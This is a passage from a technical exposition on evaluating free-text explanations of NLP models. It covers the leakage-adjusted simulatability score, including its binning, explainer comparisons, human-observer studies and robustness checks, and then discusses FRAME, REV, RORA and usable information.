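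To correct this, they used Platt scaling, which fits a curve relating the raw probabilities to how often the predictions were right. After calibration, the observer should be able to name the output from explanations with a leakage probability of 0.8 about 80% of the time. The published code fits the curve separately for each source of explanations, because the same raw probability can correspond to different accuracies for different explainers.

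The rest of the calculation resembles ordinary LAS:

1. Divide the range of calibrated probabilities into evenly spaced bins.
2. Average the gain over the input-only baseline within each bin.
3. Average the bins, giving each the same weight however many items it contains.

As the number of bins grows, the score approaches the average gain across the whole range of leakage probabilities. If the gain changes linearly with leakage, the number of bins should make little difference, since the average over the range lies near the middle of the line. If the relationship is curved, a few wide bins can give a different score from many narrow ones. But narrow bins are noisier. Dividing the 950 CoS-E questions into 100 bins leaves fewer than ten in each on average, and a bin with a single question counts as much as one with many.

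Hase and colleagues tried between 2 and 100 bins. Their LAS estimates typically varied by less than one point, and the ranking of the explainers almost always stayed the same, so using two bins had little effect on their results. However, every version used the same observer to judge leakage, so the observer's mistakes would affect them all. Hase and colleagues recommend testing different numbers of bins whenever possible, especially when the gain doesn't change linearly with the probability of leakage.

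## What the first leakage-adjusted results showed

Hase and colleagues used LAS to compare four ways of generating explanations, with human explanations as a reference. They also checked the scores against people's predictions and ratings, and tried to train a model to generate higher-scoring explanations.

### Four explainers

The four explainers differ in two design choices. A reasoning explainer (RE) generates its explanation from the input alone, while a rationalizing explainer (RA) also receives a label to explain. In a serial-task design (ST), one network generates the explanation and a second network uses it, along with the input, to predict a label. In a multi-task design (MT), a single network produces both the label and the explanation, without using the explanation to predict the label.

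| | Explanation from the input alone | Explanation for a given label |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier uses the explanation** | ST-RE | ST-RA |
| **One network does both tasks** | MT-RE | MT-RA |

ST-RE follows the system that Rajani and colleagues introduced with CoS-E, and MT-RA follows the e-SNLI network of Camburu and colleagues. The other two designs were new. Hase and colleagues built all four from T5-Base, so none had the advantage of a stronger underlying language model.

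ST-RA generates a separate explanation for every possible answer. For the question about John's hose, it would have generated one each for the garden shed, the hardware store and the garage. Its classifier then scored each answer with its explanation, and the garage scored highest. The false claim about old hoses came from ST-RA.

MT-RE has the weakest connection between label and explanation. The network produces both from the same input with shared weights, but doesn't use either one to produce the other. The explanation can therefore easily support a different label from the one the network outputs.

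### The scores

The table gives results for the SNLI test set and the CommonsenseQA development set, with 95% confidence intervals for LAS. "Accuracy" is the observer's accuracy when it has both the input and the explanation.

| Explanations | LAS, SNLI | LAS, CommonsenseQA | Accuracy, SNLI | Accuracy, CommonsenseQA | BLEU, SNLI | BLEU, CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.31 ± 1.97 | 14.73 ± 3.84 | 98.36 | 90.11 | – | – |
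| ST-RA | 6.74 ± 4.53 | 10.32 ± 3.39 | 99.84 | 88.53 | 20.94 | 7.14 |
| MT-RA | 4.34 ± 4.12 | −1.31 ± 4.04 | 99.97 | 92.31 | 19.41 | 5.43 |
| ST-RE | 0.55 ± 0.87 | 3.76 ± 1.83 | 93.87 | 82.21 | 19.96 | 7.12 |
| MT-RE | −15.83 ± 1.81 | −7.07 ± 3.59 | 93.72 | 81.05 | 19.54 | 6.33 |

ST-RA scored about as well as human explanations on both datasets. Hase and colleagues caution that this shows only a similar effect on the observer, not that ST-RA's explanations matched human ones in every respect. The comparison is also inexact because the observer predicted gold labels when given human explanations, but predicted ST-RA's outputs when given ST-RA's explanations. Scores can't be compared across the two datasets because they depend on how hard each task is.

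Differences in the explainers' task accuracy don't account for these results. Accuracy ranged from 87.67% to 88.44% on SNLI and from 66.74% to 69.26% on CommonsenseQA. None of the explainers differed significantly from a T5 model that gave no explanations, so learning to explain had no measurable effect on accuracy.

With MT-RA's explanations, the observer predicted all but about three of the 9,824 SNLI outputs, yet the LAS was only 4.34. Suppose the observer could predict 92% of the outputs from the input alone. The explanations could add at most eight points, and nearly all of that gain would be in the leaking group, because explanations that make the output this easy to predict usually give it away. If the few non-leaking explanations made no difference, LAS, which averages the two groups' gains, would be ½ × (8 + 0) = 4.

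The score is also uncertain because so few explanations were non-leaking. Its interval on the test set runs from 0.22 to 8.46. On the SNLI development set, the same explainer scored 2.70 ± 8.59, so the effect could be clearly harmful or clearly helpful.

Hase and colleagues report that LAS does not correlate with BLEU or with the observer's raw accuracy. The table supports this claim only in part. ST-RA has the highest BLEU and the highest LAS of the four explainers on each dataset, and ranking the five sources by raw accuracy on SNLI gives almost the same order as ranking them by LAS. Individual comparisons support the claim better. MT-RE and MT-RA have nearly the same BLEU on SNLI, but their LAS differs by 20 points. On CommonsenseQA, MT-RA gives the observer its highest accuracy but has a negative LAS.

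### Why rationalizing explainers scored higher

Each rationalizing explainer outscored its reasoning counterpart on both datasets. Hase and colleagues attributed the low scores of the two reasoning explainers to different causes. MT-RE's non-leaking explanations tended to mislead the observer. ST-RE's explanations tended to leak the output when the observer could already guess it from the input, which left little room to improve the observer's predictions.

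Wiegreffe and colleagues found a similar pattern with RQ, their gold-label measure. They compared a model that generates an explanation from the input alone with one that generates a label and an explanation together:

- On version 1.0 of CoS-E, RQ was −12.11 for explanations from the input alone and −6.21 for those generated with a label.
- On version 1.11, the scores were −12.77 and −6.06.
- On e-SNLI, they were −1.63 and −0.86.

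They argue that an explanation should depend on the label as well as the input. Otherwise, a model trained on a text with several kinds of annotation, such as word senses and grammatical structure, would produce the same explanation for all of them. A model that isn't given the label must also guess it implicitly before justifying it. The difference may be smaller on e-SNLI because it has far more training examples per label, which makes the guess easier.

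This advantage doesn't show that rationalizing explanations are more faithful. MT-RA may score higher than MT-RE only because its explanations match its labels more often. A model that receives the label can generate a justification for it regardless of what led to the choice, and ST-RA does this even for the answers it doesn't choose. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that a large network could learn to label inputs and imitate human explanations equally well without using shared information for the two tasks. They also quote Narang and colleagues, who had trained T5 to explain its outputs and warned that it could "just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation".

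ST-RA has a somewhat better claim to faithfulness because its classifier uses the explanations. But the classifier also receives the question, and Kumar and Talukdar's experiments with NILE showed that a similar classifier could rely on an explanation's form while mostly ignoring its content.

### Replacing the observer with experts

To test whether T5 was a reasonable substitute for a human observer, three of the researchers did its prediction task on 600 items. The items came from both datasets, with explanations from people or from ST-RA. Each item received three predictions, one from the input, one from the explanation and one from both, for a total of 1,800. No researcher saw the same item in more than one of these conditions. Unlike T5, the researchers were not trained on the explainers' outputs.

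People and T5 agreed fairly well about leakage, with a rank correlation of 0.53 (1 would be perfect agreement). Their labels matched on 468 of the 600 items. In the most common disagreement, a person could name the output from the explanation alone but T5 couldn't. This happened for 87 of the 214 explanations that T5 marked as non-leaking. These errors matter because the non-leaking group determines half the score.

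Agreement about whether an explanation helped was weaker, with a rank correlation of 0.29. The table counts items by their gain with each kind of observer.

| | Human gain −1 | Human gain 0 | Human gain +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T5 gain −1** | 23 | 56 | 6 |
| **T5 gain 0** | 29 | 278 | 49 |
| **T5 gain +1** | 5 | 104 | 50 |

When an explanation corrected T5's prediction, it corrected the human's only 31% of the time. In most other cases it made no difference to the human's prediction, often because the person could already predict the output from the input. Explanations that made T5's prediction wrong usually didn't make the human's wrong either. For example, one SNLI pair describes taking a break to watch some TV and taking a never-ending break. The explanation, that some TV isn't enough for a never-ending break, turned T5's correct prediction into a wrong one but had no effect on the human's.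 Hase and colleagues therefore expect LAS to be somewhat closer to zero with human observers.

A weak correlation for single items doesn't rule out a useful average, since individual errors can cancel out over thousands of items. But the experts evaluated only human and ST-RA explanations, so their predictions can't show whether human observers would produce the same ranking of the four explainers as T5.

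### The gap between human and model observers

People were better at predicting labels chosen by humans, and models were better at predicting model outputs. The difference in accuracy averaged 12.83 percentage points across datasets and observers. Hase and colleagues call this "pragmatic drift". The term comes from *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020), where it means a difference between how a person interprets a message and the interpretation its sender assumes.

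In that work, one network (the speaker) described a target image so that a second network (the listener) could pick it out from a pair. The two networks trained together, and people then took the listener's place. When the speaker learned only from success at the game, the listener network chose correctly in 98% of the difficult games, but people were right half the time, no better than chance.

The problem also occurred when the language was fluent and accurate. In another experiment, the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for the target image. As Lazaridou and colleagues let training change more parts of the two networks, the listener's success rate rose from 88% to 96%, while people's fell from 92% to 88%. In one game, the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both images, and the listener still picked the right one. The networks had developed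 a convention that gave the sentence an extra meaning, perhaps that the hat was yellow or that the target image was darker.

The gap in the LAS study may have other causes. The four explainers hadn't trained with an observer, so they couldn't have developed such a convention with it. But T5 had trained on each explainer's outputs and explanations, and the researchers hadn't. The sample was also balanced across T5's possible leakage results and gains, which made unusual cases more common than in the full datasets. The 12.83-point gap therefore can't be attributed solely to differences in how people and models interpret explanations.

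Even experts found the human labels hard to predict. When the researchers did the tasks themselves, they agreed with the human label on 70% of the SNLI items and 72% of the CommonsenseQA items. They note that other researchers reached similar accuracy when re-annotating SNLI, and that people may hold a range of views on the right label for such items.

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) also found that algorithmic and human observers differed in accuracy. It recommends using algorithmic observers to identify promising explanations, but warns that their accuracy doesn't directly measure how useful an explanation is to people, and that small differences between explanations may not hold for human observers. The same caution applies to LAS: the 20-point difference between MT-RE and MT-RA on SNLI is much more likely to matter to people than the difference of about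 two points between ST-RA and MT-RA.

### Crowd ratings followed leakage

Hase and colleagues also collected ratings for 200 items from each dataset. For each item, crowdworkers saw five explanations in random order, one from each explainer and one from a person, without knowing their source. They rated from 1 to 5 how well each explanation told them why the answer had been chosen. They were instructed to judge how well an explanation supported the answer, even if it wasn't literally true, and to give low ratings to explanations that only repeated the answer. The researchers excluded workers who gave high ratings to explanations that plainly contradicted the answer, leaving 902 of 1,200 responses.

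The ratings did not track the gains that make up LAS. Among leaking explanations on SNLI, the average rating was 2.96 when the explanation misled the observer, 3.25 when it made no difference and 3.18 when it helped. Explanations that made no difference also had the highest average rating in the other three groups (non-leaking on SNLI, and both groups on CommonsenseQA). Some of these averages are imprecise, with intervals of up to ±0.46, so a modest relationship could have gone undetected.

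Leakage predicted the ratings better than the observer's success with the input and explanation together. In a regression on the observer's predictions, explanations that let the observer name the output without the input were rated 0.21 points higher on CommonsenseQA and 0.27 points higher on SNLI (p < .001 for both). Success with both texts was significantly associated with the ratings only on SNLI.

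The workers weren't necessarily careless. They had to judge whether an explanation supported the answer, and an explanation that clearly does so will often reveal the answer. But their ratings can't distinguish an explanation that gives a useful reason from one that makes the answer obvious. Hase and colleagues suggest that collecting ratings free of this influence may require a highly controlled setting. A study that relies on ratings could at least measure leakage and compare explanations that have the same leakage status.

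Other studies have found similar gaps between ratings and usefulness. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, the composite explanations were among the highest rated but did not clearly improve people's predictions. *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility* (Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues, 2022) compared explanations from two GPT-2 models on ECQA, one trained only to explain and the other to explain and classify. Three of the researchers judged 28.5% of the first model's explanations to be valid reasoning, but 10.7% of the second's. Yet a classifier that learned from each model's explanations chose the gold answer 46.0% of the time with the first model's and 46.8% with the second's, compared with 33.8% without explanations.

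Kunz and colleagues suggest that the second model's false statements may still have given the classifier useful context. In one example, the question was how an archaeologist felt about fake artifacts, and the proposed answer was "painful memories". The model produced an irrelevant sentence about someone afraid of being embarrassed. People would rightly rate it low, but the word "embarrassed" could have pointed the classifier towards a better answer. The target was the gold label, so this experiment measures help with the task rather than simulatability.

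*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) used GPT-5-mini as the observer and found that rewriting a model's most important evidence as fluent prose helped the observer only very slightly. Sentences built from a fixed template helped considerably more.

### Training explanations to inform without leaking

Since ordinary training doesn't target what LAS measures, Hase and colleagues tried to optimise explanations for it. They trained a multi-task explainer and an observer together. The observer learned to predict the explainer's outputs, while the explainer learned to write explanations that helped the observer without leaking those outputs. They optimised only the explanations for the observer, so the explainer couldn't succeed by switching to more predictable labels.

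LAS counts right and wrong predictions, which makes it unsuitable for gradient-based training. The researchers used the observer's probabilities (p) instead and minimised this quantity, averaged over the training items:

Explanation loss = −[α × log p(output | input and explanation) − (1 − α) × log p(output | explanation)]

The first term rewards explanations that help the observer when it also has the input. The second penalises explanations that reveal the output by themselves, and α sets the balance between them. The formula needs no input-only baseline because a prediction made from the input alone doesn't depend on the explanation. The full training objective also included the usual losses for choosing the correct label and imitating human explanations.

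There was one technical obstacle. The explainer builds a sentence by picking the most likely word at each step, and these abrupt choices block the gradients that training requires. Hase and colleagues tried two solutions:

- **Approximate SGD** uses the chosen words to calculate the loss, but treats each choice as a smooth mixture of possible words when calculating the gradients.
- **REINFORCE**, a reinforcement learning algorithm, gives each explanation a reward and makes explanations with higher rewards more likely. The reward has the same form as the bracketed part of the loss, but uses probabilities instead of their logarithms.

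With REINFORCE, α was 0.8. Suppose that, given one explanation, the observer assigns the output a probability of 0.95 both with and without the input. The explanation's reward is 0.8 × 0.95 − 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.57. If a second explanation leads to a probability of 0.90 with the input and 0.40 without it, its reward is 0.8 × 0.90 − 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.64. Training would favour the second explanation, even though it leads to a slightly lower probability when the observer has the input.

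The table compares LAS for explainers with ordinary training and with each method.

| Explainer and dataset | Ordinary training | Approximate SGD | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-RE, SNLI | −15.83 | −10.08 | −10.80 |
| MT-RA, SNLI | 4.34 | 3.03 | −0.61 |
| MT-RE, CommonsenseQA | −7.07 | −6.32 | −5.04 |
| MT-RA, CommonsenseQA | −1.31 | 3.08 | −9.15 |

Approximate SGD reduced leakage. For MT-RA on CommonsenseQA, the share of leaking explanations fell from 85.58% to 75.21%. The observer's raw accuracy also fell, from 92.31% to 87.68%, while LAS rose by 4.39 points, though that rise was not statistically significant. Of the four comparisons between ordinary training and approximate SGD, only the improvement for MT-RE on SNLI was statistically significant. Hase and colleagues advise caution about the REINFORCE results because training was unstable.

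After the significant improvement, MT-RE still scored −10.08, so its explanations did more harm than good by this measure. Retraining the ordinary version from a different random seed changed its score by more than that improvement. The researchers also chose α by comparing LAS scores, which gave the new method an advantage. However, LAS rose by 2.3 to 4.5 points in all four comparisons on the alternative data splits (SNLI development and CommonsenseQA test). The evidence suggests a small benefit from approximate SGD but doesn't establish one.

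Training an explainer with its observer also creates the conditions in which Lazaridou and colleagues found pragmatic drift. The leakage penalty could encourage this drift, since a convention that works only together with the input would help the observer without counting as leakage. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that such training may increase the drift. Their expert simulation didn't include the jointly trained explainers, so we don't know whether the new explanations would have helped people.

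## Checking whether the leakage correction can be trusted

The observer also determines which explanations count as leaking, so a different observer can produce a different LAS for the same explanations. Readers can check a published LAS for this dependence if the paper gives the group sizes, the accuracies behind the gains and the results of more than one training run. Other problems come from how LAS defines leakage, so a larger dataset or a better observer won't remove them.

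### Count the explanations in each group

LAS is undefined when every explanation leaks or when none do, because the formula divides by the number of explanations in each group. An explainer that always states its label could easily make every explanation leak.

Setting LAS₀ to zero in that case would be misleading. If the leaking group had a gain of eight points, LAS would be four, and readers couldn't tell this from a four based on both groups. It is better to report LAS₁ and the group sizes and state that LAS is undefined.

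A score based on very few non-leaking explanations is hardly more informative. Suppose the leaking group gains five points and only one explanation doesn't leak. That explanation's gain must be −100, 0 or +100 points, which makes LAS −47.5, 2.5 or 52.5. A bootstrapped confidence interval usually reveals this instability, but the bootstrap can fail too. If only three explanations in a large dataset don't leak, about one resample in 20 will contain none of them, and LAS will be undefined there.

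When a paper doesn't give the group sizes, the width of the interval can give a rough upper limit on the smaller group. Hase and colleagues report an interval of ±8.59 points for MT-RA on the SNLI development set. By a rough calculation, an interval that wide means the non-leaking group had at most about 130 explanations, even if every one of them changed whether the observer was right. Most explanations don't change that, so the group was probably much smaller. Half the score therefore came from at most about 130 of the 9,842 items.

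### Retrain the observer, then replace it

Bootstrapping shows how much a score depends on the choice of evaluation items, but not how much it depends on the random seed, which determines a network's starting point and the order of its training examples. Hase and colleagues used seed 1 for their main results and tested the seed's effect by retraining all the models with two more seeds.

| Explanations | SNLI, seed 1 | SNLI, seed 2 | SNLI, seed 3 | CommonsenseQA, seed 1 | CommonsenseQA, seed 2 | CommonsenseQA, seed 3 |
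|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.31 | 1.68 | 5.34 | 14.73 | 15.46 | 16.16 |
| ST-RA | 6.74 | 4.93 | 5.14 | 10.32 | 7.24 | 13.43 |
| MT-RA | 4.34 | 2.12 | 2.21 | −1.31 | 0.32 | 6.33 |
| ST-RE | 0.55 | 1.19 | 1.35 | 3.76 | 1.82 | 2.46 |
| MT-RE | −15.83 | −5.55 | −4.66 | −7.07 | −5.38 | −3.53 |

The ranking of the four explainers is more stable than their scores. ST-RA came first and MT-RE last in every run. But MT-RE's score on SNLI changed by more than ten points between runs, even though its interval with the first seed was only ±1.81. On CommonsenseQA, MT-RA appeared slightly harmful with one seed and clearly helpful with another.

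These differences could come from the explainer, which generates different explanations when retrained, or from the observer, whose predictions from the same explanations can change when it is retrained. For the human explanations, only the observer could change the score, because the explanations and the gold labels stayed the same. That score still ranged from 1.68 to 5.34 on SNLI, and the lowest value is outside the first seed's interval (2.34 to 6.28). Retraining the observer several times is therefore enough to evaluate a fixed set of explanations, but evaluating a method of generating explanations also requires retraining the explainer.

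Hase and colleagues also replaced T5-Base with RoBERTa-Large, another pretrained language model. On SNLI, the score for human explanations fell from 4.31 to −1.09, with an interval of ±2.69. They scored higher than ST-RE's explanations with T5 but slightly lower with RoBERTa. ST-RA still scored highest, at 4.74, but its interval of ±9.68 makes that result uninformative. The change is easiest to interpret for human explanations, because the task models for ST-RE and ST-RA also changed to RoBERTa.

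Hase and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including differences in pretraining, architecture and how efficiently the two models learn from examples. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* argues more generally that a measure of faithfulness shouldn't depend on an external model, because the same explanation from the same task model could then receive different scores.

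The observer's training data can matter as much as its architecture. Kunz and colleagues trained a classifier on a GPT-2 model's explanations, and it chose the gold answer 46.0% of the time, compared with 33.8% without explanations. A classifier trained on ECQA's human explanations and tested on the same GPT-2 explanations was right only 25.3% of the time, which is worse than with no explanations. LAS observers train on the explainer's own explanations, which resembles the first, more favourable setup, so their scores wouldn't be comparable with those from an observer trained on human explanations.

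### Compare the leakage mark with human judgement

T5 marked 214 explanations as non-leaking, but the experts found that 87 of them (41%) did leak. T5 marked another 386 as leaking, and the experts failed to name the output for 45 of those (12%).

One of those 45 was the explanation "kosher restaurant is not in new york city", for a question whose answer was New York City. T5 chose New York City from this explanation, but the expert didn't. The explanation contains the right answer but is evidence against it, so T5 may only have matched the words.

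However, the 87 cases probably overstate T5's mistakes. Both datasets have three possible answers per item, so experts guessing at random would have matched about 71 of the 214 outputs. T5 can also guess correctly, which puts an uninformative explanation in the leaking group. If T5 guessed at random, a third of uninformative explanations would end up there on SNLI, half on a yes-or-no dataset such as StrategyQA and a fifth on ECQA. The leakage mark is therefore least reliable for tasks with few possible answers.

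Even so, the choice of which explanations to move between groups can decide whether LAS is positive. In the earlier invented example, 80 leaking explanations gained 12 correct predictions, 20 non-leaking ones lost three, and LAS was zero. Suppose human judges find that eight of the 20 actually leak, roughly the share in the expert study:

| The eight reclassified explanations | LAS₀ | LAS₁ | LAS |
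|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three harmful ones | −25.0 | +13.6 | −5.7 |
| All three harmful ones | 0.0 | +10.2 | +5.1 |

The observer's predictions with and without the explanation are the same in both rows. A researcher can check for this problem by reading a sample of the non-leaking explanations and recalculating the score after correcting obvious mistakes. This takes little work because the non-leaking group is usually small.

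### A good reason can also leak

A more accurate leakage mark would still group explanations that give a reason for the label with those that only state it. In one SNLI pair, the premise describes a girl running, and the hypothesis is that a boy runs into a wall. ST-RA's explanation was "A girl is not a boy." T5 and the human expert could both predict the output from this sentence alone, so it leaks, but it also gives the reason for the contradiction. "The sentences contradict each other" would also leak, without giving any reason.

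A reason that is sufficient for an answer will often let an observer work out that answer. Some researchers treat this as a virtue. Wiegreffe and colleagues describe systems in which one model generates an explanation and a second model must choose a label from it without seeing the input, so the explanation has to be sufficient by itself. These researchers would show that their explanations are adequate by measuring accuracy from the explanation alone, which is the same measurement LAS uses to detect leakage.

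Wiegreffe and colleagues measured how often human explanations are sufficient to predict the label on their own. They trained one T5 model to predict the gold label from the explanation and another to predict it from both the explanation and the input. For CoS-E, the explanation-only model also received the answer options. The input-only figures below follow from their RQ scores.

| Observer's accuracy | e-SNLI | CoS-E v1.0 | CoS-E v1.11 |
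|---|---|---|---|
| Input only | 90.95 | 69.16 | 61.75 |
| Human explanation only | 97.67 | 84.84 | 68.63 |
| Both | 98.72 | 90.42 | 80.84 |

On all three datasets, the explanation alone was more useful than the question or sentence pair it explained. Adding the input to the explanation raised accuracy by only 1.05 points on e-SNLI, whose annotators had to write self-contained explanations. It raised accuracy by 5.58 and 12.21 points on the two versions of CoS-E, where many explanations make sense only alongside the question. For the question about eating a hamburger with friends, the human explanation was that this usually indicates a good time. A model given only this explanation has to choose between "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion" without knowing the question.

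These accuracies don't show how many explanations restate the label and how many give a sufficient reason. An explanation-only accuracy of 97.67% could occur if nearly all of them did the first or nearly all did the second. To separate the two, someone has to examine the explanations themselves, for example by removing the words that name the answer and testing whether the remaining text still reveals it. This would miss some restatements, because a synonym for the label may remain in the text.

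Hase and colleagues can partly answer this objection. They don't consider leakage a fault, and LAS doesn't penalize it, so "A girl is not a boy" can earn credit like any other explanation. But a gain in the leaking group still can't show whether the reason or the revealed label helped the observer.

Their joint training method is harder to defend on this point because its leakage penalty would discourage the explanation "A girl is not a boy" as well as sentences that merely state the label.

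### Look for sentence forms that reveal the label

"A girl is not a boy" doesn't by itself imply a contradiction. The same sentence would explain entailment if the hypothesis were that the runner isn't a boy. An observer who sees only the explanation can't know which hypothesis it refers to, but may still choose contradiction because explanations of the form "X is not Y" usually accompany that label.

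Such patterns are common in e-SNLI. *Make Up Your Mind!* (2019) observes that its explanations largely follow templates specific to each label, and *Teach Me to Explain* (2021), a review of explanation datasets, counts 28 of them. Nobody told the annotators to write this way. The thesis *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), which lists the templates, attributes them to the nature of the task. Typical examples, some from Kunz and colleagues, are:

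- **Entailment:** "X is a type of Y", "X implies Y", "if X, then Y"
- **Neutral:** "Not all X are Y"
- **Contradiction:** "X cannot be Y", or a statement that someone cannot do X and Y at the same time

These differ from the vacuous templates that the dataset's creators searched for and replaced. The form of "A dog is a type of animal" suggests entailment, but the sentence also gives a real reason, so a filter for empty explanations should keep it.

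A trained observer can exploit this without understanding the explanation. If "cannot" appears mostly with contradiction in the training data, the observer can reduce its errors by associating the two. Given an explanation without the input, it can then predict contradiction from that word, whatever X and Y are. In an example from *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!* (2023), changing "A dog is an animal" to "A dog cannot be an animal" is enough to move the sentence from an entailment template to a contradiction template.

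Generated explanations can have the same problem. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* reports that, in preliminary experiments, changing the label given to an explanation generator could change the form of its explanation. Kunz and colleagues found that only 5.2% of human explanations on e-SNLI, and less than 2% of those from their two models, added information not in the input. The rest recombined the premise and hypothesis, often in a template. They ask whether templates might suit this dataset better than free text, since templates would be clearer and more reliable.

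One way to test for leakage through form is to replace the content words with invented ones, so that "A girl is not a boy" becomes "A blick is not a dax". If the observer still names the output, the sentence's form was enough to reveal it. Another way is to compare the observer with one that hasn't had the chance to learn the templates, such as a person new to the dataset.

An explanation's form can also conflict with its meaning in context. In another SNLI pair, a man empties bins in a room full of food donations, and the hypothesis is that foods are not stored in the room by a man. ST-RA explained its output with "Food donations are not stored." T5 and the expert both predicted the output correctly from this sentence alone but got it wrong when they also had the premise and hypothesis, probably because the explanation seemed to support the hypothesis, which also contains "not stored". The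 explanation counts as leaking, but its gain is −1.

### Check whether leaks occur on easy inputs

According to the causal diagram behind LAS, comparing explanations with the same leakage status should remove the effect of leakage. This works only if leaking and non-leaking explanations don't differ in some other way that affects the gain. Input difficulty is an obvious candidate. An explainer that can easily predict the answer may write an explanation that makes it clear, and the observer is also likely to predict the answer easily from the same input.

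For example, the explanation for the girl in the wool hat leaked the output, but its gain was zero because T5 and the expert could already predict the output from the premise and hypothesis. Hase and colleagues found this pattern in ST-RE's explanations generally.

Easy inputs limit how much an explanation can raise the observer's accuracy. If the observer correctly predicts 95% of the outputs in the leaking group without explanations, LAS₁ can't exceed five points, whereas at 60% it could reach 40.

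An invented comparison shows how this can distort a ranking. Suppose a dataset has 50 easy items with an input-only baseline of 95% and 50 hard items with a baseline of 60%. Two explainers each leak on half the items. Their leaking explanations always lead to a correct prediction, and their non-leaking explanations have no effect:

| Explainer | LAS₀ | LAS₁ | LAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks on the easy items | 0 | +5 | 2.5 |
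| Leaks on the hard items | 0 | +40 | 20 |

The second explainer scores eight times as high, although neither helped the observer except by leaking. The groups are the same size, so LAS equals the raw gain and the adjustment doesn't reduce the difference.

Input-only accuracy should therefore be reported separately for the leaking and non-leaking groups. If two explainers have very different baselines in the same group, a fairer comparison would use only items of similar difficulty. This requires enough non-leaking explanations at each level of difficulty, which e-SNLI may not provide.

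### What FRAME tests

Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *FRAME*, proposed a way to test simulatability metrics themselves. The difficulty is that nobody knows what score an ordinary explanation deserves. They therefore used a reference explanation that consists only of the task model's predicted label, which is certain to be consistent with the output. They then required a good metric to satisfy three axioms:

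1. The reference explanation should score higher than any other.
2. The score should stay about the same if the reference is reworded, and change if its meaning changes.
3. The reference should score about the same whether the task model is accurate or inaccurate, because a label always gives full information about itself.

Chan and colleagues compared four metrics on e-SNLI and both versions of CoS-E, using T5-Base by default. To test the third axiom, they also varied the task model's size and training data. Three of the metrics use observers pretrained on a large collection of text. They suspected that the knowledge of language gained in pretraining obscures the explanation's contribution. The observer in their alternative, NP-GH-Pred, has the same architecture but starts from random weights and learns only from the task model's outputs.

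The table shows the reference explanation's gain, followed by the difference between its gains on correct and incorrect outputs. A higher gain is better under the first axiom, and a smaller difference is better under the third.

| Metric | Gain, e-SNLI | Gain, CoS-E v1.0 | Gain, CoS-E v1.11 | Difference, e-SNLI | Difference, CoS-E v1.0 | Difference, CoS-E v1.11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-Gold (task model observes itself) | −7.27 | −34.39 | −35.63 | 6.81 | 23.41 | 25.48 |
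| GH-Gold (pretrained, predicts gold label, as in RQ) | −1.70 | 17.93 | 21.16 | 20.18 | 27.56 | 22.61 |
| GH-Pred (pretrained, predicts model's output) | 9.10 | 18.60 | 22.17 | 32.97 | 23.20 | 25.47 |
| NP-GH-Pred (not pretrained, predicts model's output) | 54.77 | 23.83 | 23.48 | 1.85 | 5.37 | 6.28 |

F-Gold can never show a positive gain, because the task model predicts its own output perfectly from the input. GH-Pred resembles the simulatability gain in LAS, without the leakage adjustment. Its differences are probably large because a pretrained observer can solve the task. From the input alone, the observer tends to predict the right answer, so it misses the model's errors. On those items, an explanation that restates the model's label can improve the observer's predictions more.

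Overall, NP-GH-Pred did best on the first and third axioms, and GH-Gold did best on the second. Changing the reference's meaning moved GH-Gold's score by 83 to 84 points on CoS-E, compared with about 26 for NP-GH-Pred. Chan and colleagues suggest that training on gold labels may make an observer more sensitive to meaning.

The new metric's high gain on e-SNLI isn't clear evidence that it is better. A gain of 54.77 points means that its observer predicted at most about 45% of the outputs from the input alone, and a weaker observer leaves more room for any explanation to help. On CoS-E v1.0, the gain was only 23.83 points. If the observer had always used the label correctly, its input-only accuracy would have been about 76%, which is implausible for a network that had learned English from 7,610 training questions. It must often have failed to output an answer that it had been given. Chan and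 colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, that an observer without pretraining may reason less like the task model.

The researchers also tested the first axiom with five people and 50 questions from CoS-E v1.0. People can't forget their language, so the researchers shifted every letter by one place in the alphabet ("hello" became "ifmmp") to imitate an observer without pretraining. The reference explanation's gain was 71.60 points with the encrypted text and 51.60 with ordinary text. The participants could still match an encrypted label to one of the encrypted options without understanding either.

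The third axiom suggests checking LAS by calculating it separately for correct and incorrect outputs. A large difference between the two scores would indicate that LAS depends on the task model's accuracy, though the non-leaking groups may be too small to measure that difference precisely.

FRAME can't show whether a leakage adjustment works, because its first axiom requires a restated label, such as "garage", to score higher than any explanation of why the hose was there. Chan and colleagues concede that a restated label provides very little information about how a model reasons, but they consider leakage a separate issue. They say their observer could be used within LAS, though they didn't test the combination.

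## How REV and RORA treat explanations that restate the label

LAS sorts explanations by whether they leak the label, but it can't measure how much a leaking explanation adds beyond the label. Two later metrics, REV and RORA, are designed to measure this. REV compares each explanation with a vacuous sentence built from the same input and label. RORA trains the observer to ignore the words that give the label away. Both use the probability that the observer assigns to the label, whereas LAS and RQ only count whether its prediction is right.

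### Usable information

Suppose a model has to decide whether a movie review is positive or negative, and the two labels are equally common. Without the review, it can do no better than give each label a probability of 0.5. After reading the review, it might give the right label 0.9. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right label. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.693 without the review and 0.105 with it. The drop of 0.588 is the information about the label that the model could use from the review.

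Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this idea into a general definition. It starts from a family of models, V, such as every model that someone could produce by fine-tuning T5. One member of the family has the lowest average loss when it sees no input, and another has the lowest average loss when it sees the input. The usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

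V-information = lowest average loss without the input − lowest average loss with the input

The amount of usable information in a text depends on the model family. In Shannon's classical theory, an encrypted message contains as much information about an opponent's plans as the plain text, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. For a family of ordinary language models, the encrypted message has almost no usable information, and decrypting it creates some. Usable information is therefore a suitable measure for explanations, because a sentence that only spells out what follows from the input adds nothing by Shannon's measure but can still help a particular observer.

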